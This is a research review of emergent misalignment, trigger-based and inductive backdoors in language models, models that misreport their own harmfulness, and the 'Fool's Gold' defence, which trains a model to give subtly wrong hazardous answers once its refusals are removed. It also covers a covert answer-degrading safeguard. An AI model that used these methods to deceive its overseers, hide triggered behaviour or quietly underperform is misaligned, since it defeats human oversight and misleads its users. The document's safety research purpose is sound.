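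Researchers can partly predict how far the behaviour will spread, even though they have no agreed explanation for it. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) used a model's behaviour in its training area to predict its behaviour elsewhere. For models not used for calibration, the predictions explained a median of 67% of the variation for an unsafe persona and 94% for a flattering one. A builder could use these predictions to choose between designs, although their accuracy varied by model and subject.

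### Hostility that appears only with a cue

At first, emergent misalignment looked easy to repair. The OpenAI team fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code and brought its misalignment down to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice reduced misalignment almost as much, but was less effective at stopping the model from writing insecure code.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether repairs like this last when a prompt resembles the original training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model passed the usual tests, but when the system prompt told it to format its answer as Python code, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without that instruction. They call this conditional misalignment. The rate was small, but much more misalignment remained when they mixed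 the good and bad examples together.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, such as telling the model that it is malicious, so that the training has less effect on how the model behaves without the instruction. But versions of GPT-4.1 trained this way on insecure code became hostile again under innocent instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking". In a related test on DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced misalignment under the original instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%.

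Models trained on the control data, in which users had asked for insecure code, turned out to be able to give misaligned answers too. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost none in response to ordinary prompts, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect.

A builder can also tie hostility to a trigger. In one version of Betley and colleagues' original study, broad hostility appeared only with the trigger. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three model families only on harmful advice, with no good examples for contrast, and always included an instruction to put the answer between two tags. The models still mostly behaved well when the instruction was missing.

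| Model and training data | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% (coding context) | Betley and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% (code format) | Dubiński and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% (code format) | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5, harmful medical advice | 0.0% | 22.8% (tags) | Saxena |
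| Llama 3.1, harmful medical advice | 0.2% | 13.0% (tags) | Saxena |
| Gemma 3, harmful medical advice | 1.0% | 12.2% (tags) | Saxena |
| Qwen 2.5, risky financial advice | 16.3% | 40.0% (tags) | Saxena |

Spillover alone therefore can't deter an attacker, because the damage may appear only when the trigger is present, which makes it less likely to expose the model or bother its builder. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a fifth of the training recipes were for fish and contained poison. After this training, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to some questions about the sea but none to the ordinary versions of those questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark, matched the original model's.

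But the confinement isn't reliable. The financial model's misbehavior spread well beyond the intended conditions, which Saxena attributes to ideas about risk and investment appearing throughout general knowledge. Reworded triggers also worked. A model trained to misbehave when told to begin with "it looks like a duck" misbehaved even more often when the phrase was "it quacks like a duck".

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, offer an explanation for the leaks. They fine-tuned 120 models to show habits such as flattery, cheating on coding tests and mentioning goblins, each under one of 15 system prompts, and measured how narrowly the habit stayed with its prompt:

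$$\Delta = B_{\text{training prompt}} - \text{average of } B_{\text{other prompts}}$$

Here $B$ is how strongly the model shows the habit. A large $\Delta$ means the habit stayed confined to the setting in which the builder trained it. Habits spread further when the training prompt left the model close to its default character, as "You are a helpful assistant" does. Distance from that character correlated with narrowness at 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model. Adding a trigger to the training data may therefore not be enough to confine a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues also developed a training penalty that preserves the default character. It reduced cheating on coding tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried.

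### Backdoors from harmless facts

Anyone who read the training data in these experiments closely could find poisoned recipes, bad advice or flawed code. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues reported that harmless data can also change a model's character. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), training on outdated bird names can shift the identity a model adopts.

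Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. The 90 all used a distinctive format. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the trained model normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt used the format, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies to a question about its name and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the usual test questions.

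Betley and colleagues use the term "inductive backdoor" for a backdoor whose trigger and behaviour the model learns by generalising from its training data instead of memorising them. This makes inspecting the data a weaker defence, because each example may look harmless on its own. It also gives the builder less control, because the model fills in the behaviour from whatever it associates with the character. An inductive backdoor would therefore be of little use to a builder who needs the model to run one exact command at one exact moment.

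### Does the deception spread to the builder?

The argument that it would runs as follows:

1. Training a model to harm its users covertly makes it broadly hostile and less honest.
2. When the builder uses the model, the builder is just another user.
3. The model will therefore be hostile and dishonest toward the builder too.

The models trained to turn hostile when a trigger appears weaken the first premise. A saboteur who trained such a model can leave the trigger out and, on the evidence so far, would mostly get ordinary answers. But the saboteur probably most wants the truth about the sabotage itself, such as where the model hid a flaw. Questions about that resemble the training data, and the share of GPT-4o's answers that were misaligned rose from 20% to 65% when prompts resembled that data.

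Evidence on these models' self-descriptions is mixed. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked GPT-4.1 models to rate their own harmfulness from 0 to 1. Models trained on wrong trivia answers averaged 0.62 and models trained on insecure code averaged 0.36, while unaltered models rated themselves near zero. The ratings broadly tracked how harmful the models' answers were, and they fell when further training improved the models' behaviour. A builder might conclude from this that it is worth asking a model how harmful it is.

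Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested a Qwen model trained on insecure code. For 65% of the questions, at least one of its ten answers was harmful. Yet when they showed it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled, it chose the aligned one in every trial. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice nearly always chose the misaligned one. The model trained on insecure code also picked out its own harmless answers 97% of the time but its harmful ones only 14% of the time.

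It is unclear whether the code model was lying. A preliminary look at its internal activity suggested that it encodes harmful behaviour and self-assessment separately, so it may have had no accurate self-description to conceal. Either way, a builder who needs a true report does not get one. How training changes a model's self-assessment seems to depend on the model as well as the training data, since insecure code raised the self-ratings of both GPT-4.1 and Qwen, but Qwen still described itself as aligned.

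The questioner is anonymous in all these experiments, so the model has no sign in the conversation that it is talking to its builder. The results therefore provide little evidence about the second premise.

Other work shows that models can treat people differently. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses models that other researchers trained to answer factual questions falsely when a message contains, for example, a female name. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a model that, like one in AuditBench, favours people who appear to be Anthropic researchers and denies doing so. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to negotiate for a client without revealing the client's private information. The training reduced leaks by 31 to 44 percentage points. That experiment has a principal and an outsider, but the models learn only to withhold information from the outsider,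 and their task makes clear whom they represent.

A model trained to sabotage strangers and help its builder could plausibly generalize in two ways. It might learn to be malicious in general, with an exception for the builder only on the trained tasks. Or it might learn to act like a spy, who deceives everyone except the people they work for. The teaching control gives some support to the second possibility, because providing a reason for the insecure code largely prevented the broad hostility. Loyalty to a builder could be such a reason.

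### An experiment with a recognisable builder

To find out which of these happens, researchers could give the builder a recognisable sign, such as a code name, and train several versions of the same model. They could use confidently wrong trivia answers instead of code with real security flaws, since these answers also cause emergent misalignment and are much safer to work with.

| Version | Answers to strangers in training | Answers to the builder in training | What it would establish |
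|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Correct | Correct | The normal rate of errors and hostile answers |
| No exception | Covertly wrong | Covertly wrong | How far the harm spreads without protection |
| Builder exception | Covertly wrong | Correct | Whether the builder is spared outside the trained subject |
| Open errors | Wrong on request | Correct | Whether secrecy causes the spread |

During training, the builder would ask only about trivia. In the test, the builder would ask about medicine, money, the model's goals and its treatment of strangers. If $H$ is the share of hostile or knowingly false answers that the builder receives on these new subjects, the spillover is

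$$S = H_{\text{builder exception}} - H_{\text{control}}$$

To identify the knowingly false answers, the researchers could show the model one of its wrong answers in a fresh conversation, without saying where it came from, and ask it to find any mistakes. If it finds the error there but tells the builder the answer was correct, it has probably lied. If it misses the error both times, it may lack the information. Trials with an impostor who uses a similar code name would measure how well the model recognises its builder.

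The test would need many conversations, because even a model that rarely lied to its builder could ruin a plan. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no lies in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. Ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 answers without a lie, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Saxena's 400 answers per condition could not have ruled out a rate of 0.5% at that confidence.

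Researchers could also train the model to be candid with the builder about its sabotage. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that models trained to admit factual errors became more likely to confess hidden objectives when questioned. If training a model to admit errors can make it confess its objectives, training it to confess to the builder might also make it confess to the people it was meant to deceive.

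## Models designed to mislead people who remove their safeguards

A developer can also train a model to answer falsely under one condition as a defence, to deceive anyone who tampers with it. Computer security has long used deception defensively. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes honeypots, which are systems with no real purpose, so anyone who touches one is suspect. It also describes honeywords, which are fake passwords that expose a thief who tries to use them.

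AI researchers have borrowed the idea. The system in *HoneyTrap* (2026) answers harmless questions normally but misleads suspected attackers while appearing to make progress. *Let Them Steal* (2026) mentions an earlier method that plants a backdoor which activates only in stolen copies of a model, so the owner can detect the theft. Neither helps much when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone may copy them and an attacker can discard any software the developer wrapped around the model.

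### How Fool's Gold works

In *Fool's Gold* (August 2026), Russinovich, who works at Microsoft Azure, built the deception into the model's weights. The method assumes that attackers will succeed in removing the refusals. *Guardrails Under Test*, from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, likewise describes guardrails as probably removable in all open-weight models. As released, the Fool's Gold model refuses dangerous requests and handles ordinary ones normally. After somebody strips its refusals, it answers dangerous requests fluently and confidently, but often gets a critical detail wrong. In one example, which Russinovich chose because it is harmless, a model asked how to make methamphetamine suggested aspirin, baking soda and cola. Most of the errors are subtler, such as a wrong quantity or temperature.

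This is a backdoor whose trigger is a change to the weights instead of a word or date. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates the removal of refusals and trains the model to give wrong answers in that state. Other parts of the training keep the unaltered model close to the original. Schematically, the training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{wrong answers}}(\text{stripped}) + L_{\text{refusals}}(\text{released}) + \lambda\, D(\text{released}, \text{original})$$

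where $D$ measures how far the released model's ordinary answers have drifted from the original's, and $\lambda$ sets how much that drift counts.

A harmless experiment shows that simulating the attack during training matters. Russinovich trained versions of Qwen3-14B to begin certain answers with a fixed marker word. With the simulation, the marker's average probability rose from 0.55% in the released state to 99.98% after a real attack. With ordinary training, it fell from 78.31% to 0.14%.

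The threat model is fairly narrow. It assumes that the developer is releasing a new model and keeps the undefended original private. It also assumes that the attacker can alter the released weights in any way and ask the model unlimited questions, but has no independent source of correct answers. The defence does not protect against jailbreaks, which don't change the weights. When Russinovich jailbroke the defended Qwen3-14B, its answers were no less accurate than the original's.

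### How often the answers were wrong

Russinovich tested eight models on requests about chemical and biological hazards, none of which were in the models' training data. He used GPT-4.1 to judge whether each answer had a fatal flaw, meaning that the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why.

| Model | Fatally flawed answers after refusal removal, undefended | Same, with Fool's Gold |
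|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.9% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.8% | 51.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.2% | 72.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.8% | 85.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6.4% | 61.7% |

Seven models passed the 40% threshold that Russinovich had set in advance, and Qwen3.5-9B failed. The wrong answers also looked convincing. On a standard jailbreak grader, which scores apparent quality from 0 to 1, the defended models scored within 0.18 of the undefended ones in 14 of 16 comparisons. The defended Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than its undefended version.

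The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. A specialist in these hazards, who didn't know the judge's verdicts, confirmed 85.7% of the fatal flaws that the judge had found, but also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers it had passed. If $q$ is the judge's rate, the corrected rate is roughly

$$q_{\text{expert}} = 0.857\,q + 0.404\,(1 - q)$$

This correction cuts the gap between defended and undefended models by about half. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates become about 63% and 46%. The correction is rough because it relies on one expert, who could not decide on 39 of 140 answers.

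### When an unreliable answer stops paying

An attacker doesn't need every answer to be right, and the defence doesn't need every answer to be wrong. What matters is whether acting on an unchecked answer is worth the risk. Let $V$ be the value of a correct answer to the attacker, $C$ the cost of acting on a wrong one and $q$ the share of answers that are wrong. The expected gain from acting on one answer is

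$$E = (1 - q)V - qC$$

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 units and acting on a wrong one costs 150 units in materials, time and risk of arrest. If 10% of answers are wrong, the attacker gains 75 units on average. If 60% are wrong, the attacker loses 50. The model stops paying when

$$q = \frac{V}{V + C} = \frac{100}{100 + 150} = 40\%$$

An attacker who knows about the defence can do this calculation and give up, while one who doesn't may keep spending money on procedures that fail. The defence therefore doesn't have to be secret, as long as the attacker can't tell which answers are wrong.

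The break-even point varies widely between attackers. If a correct answer is worth 1,000 units and a mistake still loses 150, the model is worth using until about 87% of its answers are wrong. Of the eight models, only Qwen3-14B exceeded that level by the judge's count, and none would after the expert's correction. The argument is therefore weakest for attackers who value success very highly and care little about failure, which may describe some terrorists. The correction also weakens the argument for the first attacker, because the undefended Qwen3.5-27B, with 46% of its answers wrong, would already be unprofitable and the defence would add nothing.

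Checking changes the calculation. Suppose the attacker can test an answer perfectly for $k$ units before acting on it, and that each new answer has the same independent chance of being right. Finding a correct one takes $1/(1-q)$ attempts on average, so the expected gain is

$$E_{\text{check}} = V - \frac{k}{1 - q}$$

If 60% of answers are wrong and each check uses 20 units, the first attacker gains 50 units on average by checking, instead of losing 50. At 40 units per check, that gain disappears. Fool's Gold increases the effort needed to get a true answer, and whether that effort becomes too great depends mainly on how much each check requires.

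### What weakened the defence

Attackers can recover correct details by asking the same thing repeatedly, because correct details tend to recur while false ones often vary. In a test of 24 requests per model, Russinovich combined 64 answers to each request and recovered a fully correct procedure for 62.5% of requests to the defended Qwen3.5-27B, 25% for Gemma and 8.3% for Qwen3-14B. The rate for Qwen3-14B was low partly because it repeated the same false details. In a larger test, 15 of its combined answers looked reliable enough to accept, but ten of them had a false critical detail.

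When Russinovich removed Qwen3-14B's refusals by rewarding compliance, more than half of its answers still had fatal flaws, because the reward measured willingness to answer, not whether the answers were true. Extra training on harmless material reduced the share of flawed answers from 83.4% to 42.4%, but the answers became vaguer, and the share of critical details that were correct stayed at about 16%.

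Training the stripped model on an outside source's answers to dangerous questions weakened the defence much more. It cut the flawed share to 29.5% and raised the share of correct details to 38%, still below the undefended model's 52.6%. When the outside answers were deliberately false, the training did not repair the model, so the improvement came from the information in the answers, which an attacker would need to get from another source.

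### The cost to ordinary users

The measured drawbacks were mostly small for people who use the model as released. Refusal rates for harmful requests stayed within two percentage points of the originals', and scores on a test of school mathematics never fell by more than two points. But the defended models held back more on harmless requests, by 0.6 to 9.2 points depending on the model.

Laboratory work is a more worrying exception. The defended gpt-oss-20b, which nobody had tampered with, gave a specific wrong value about five percentage points more often than the original on harmless questions about biology protocols. A biologist could waste weeks on such an error. Most of the other models changed less, so the problem may depend on the model, but a developer would still have to rule it out before release.

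### An attacker who wants honesty and can't get it

The attacker in this scenario wants an honest model, as the argument that attackers preserve honesty assumes. Fool's Gold undermines the premise that removing refusals need not damage honesty, because the edit that makes the model obedient also makes it unreliable. Attackers who inspect the result will probably think they succeeded, since the model complies with almost everything and sounds competent.

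Tampering can damage a model's answers even without such a defence. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how well safeguards survive tampering, warns that an altered model may score as harmful because it complies, even though it has lost much of its ability to give useful help. Fafuła's altered models made more optimistic predictions about share prices. With Fool's Gold, by contrast, the developer chose the fault to target the attacker's purpose.

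Some models may also mislead malicious users even though no developer planned it. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models by giving them harmful requests and an explicit choice between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply by giving a harmless fake answer. Many often chose the fake, while others, such as GPT-5, almost never did. The researchers found no clear cause. The models could still refuse, so the result doesn't establish what they would do if that safeguard were removed.

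It is unclear whether a Fool's Gold model is lying, meaning that it has the right answer and withholds it. When Russinovich asked the stripped Qwen3-14B to check its own answers, it flagged both true and false details. A probe of its internal activity separated flawed answers from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.969. But a classifier given only the text reached 0.927, so the probe may have been detecting differences in how the answers were written. Either way, as with other fixed backdoors, the developer can test the model's behaviour before release and doesn't need truthful reports from it.

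### Researchers and other innocent users

People remove refusals for legitimate reasons, and many more download a copy that someone else has altered. Security defenders are among those whom overcautious safeguards can obstruct. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, after the guardrails on closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. Russinovich trained the Fool's Gold models on chemical and biological hazards, but the errors spread to other harmful requests that call for a procedure. A security team that used a stripped copy for a similar investigation might therefore get false answers while it was responding to an attack.

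A wrong answer can also be more dangerous than a right one. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models could have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Russinovich accepts that innocent people could be harmed. He says any release would need a signal of the model's origin and a notice on its page, to warn users that altered versions may state falsehoods confidently. Visitors to the original page would see the notice, but anyone who uploads an altered copy writes a new page and can leave the warning out. The renamed and impersonated models on Hugging Face suggest that some would.

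A Fool's Gold model would also mislead safety testers who remove a model's refusals to measure what a malicious user could do with it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A test that scores only whether an answer contains the expected kind of material would make the model look as dangerous as it would be without the defence. One such benchmark, FORTRESS, did not lower the scores of 24 high-scoring answers after Russinovich falsified them. A test of correctness, by contrast, could understate the danger from an attacker who can repair the model. Testers would need the developer to tell them about the defence, and probably to lend them the undefended original.

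### Checking answers elsewhere

Attackers could look up the details in a textbook or ask another model. Russinovich replies that they would have to check every critical detail, because nothing marks the false ones. On Qwen3-14B, combining 64 answers yielded a fully correct procedure for 4.2% of requests without checking, 16.1% when the attacker could check half the details, and 41.7% when they could check all of them. Most requests failed even with perfect checking, partly because checking can't supply a true value that the model never produces.

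The threat model excludes anyone who can get the true values elsewhere, on the grounds that this person already has what the defence is meant to withhold. That is reasonable for an expert with a laboratory, but less so for an amateur who asks a second model. Russinovich didn't test how well another model could check the values. The defence also fails if the undefended original becomes public, so it can't protect models that developers have already released. It would be most useful for a new model that contains dangerous information missing from older models and public sources.

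### Training dishonesty into a model people must trust

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* considers using fake answers as a honeypot and advises against it. In a small trial, a honeypot prompt removed the refusals that normally signal that an automated attack has failed, and a probe classified 96% of the seemingly harmful answers as fake. But the researchers warn that the dishonesty could spread to other subjects, cause emergent misalignment and give developers a false sense of security. They also argue that deception undermines trust even when it prevents harm.

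However, the same researchers found no relationship between a model's readiness to fake harmful answers and its general tendency to lie. Fool's Gold also penalises changes to the released model's behaviour, and the results for ordinary users suggest that this mostly works. But its tests cover only knowledge, mathematics, instructions, refusals and laboratory protocols, so they would miss a model that had become hostile only in certain contexts. The damage from training on insecure code sometimes persisted in this way after apparent repairs.

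Developers' published principles are also in tension with the method. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* says the company's general-access models should be open about withholding help, as a "transparent conscientious objector", and should basically never deceive anyone they interact with. It adds that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of what it is. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. That promise concerns its own products, so it wouldn't rule out a defence hidden in downloadable weights.

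Anthropic tried something similar in June 2026. The documentation for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that the system would quietly make the model less effective when it detected work on developing frontier language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) gives a security reason for the secrecy: attackers who can see which prompts are blocked can use that information to find ones that work. But users couldn't report mistakes they couldn't see, and safety researchers couldn't tell whether a bad answer was deliberate. Within days Anthropic made the safeguard visible, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* quotes the company's admission that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

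Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes that companies pledge not to alter answers through undisclosed, conditional interventions while a model runs, and that they announce any disclosed ones prominently. Fool's Gold could meet the spirit of that proposal if its notice were prominent enough. It is also easier to justify than the Fable safeguard, because it is meant to activate only after somebody has altered the weights, whereas Fable's users had not altered the model.

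A notice doesn't help if the developer is malicious, because they could train a model to mislead anyone who modifies it, including an auditor, without disclosing it. Russinovich acknowledges that someone could misuse the method to plant misleading behaviour. Russinovich has published the training code and ways to detect and measure the effect, but has withheld the false training answers and the defended models.
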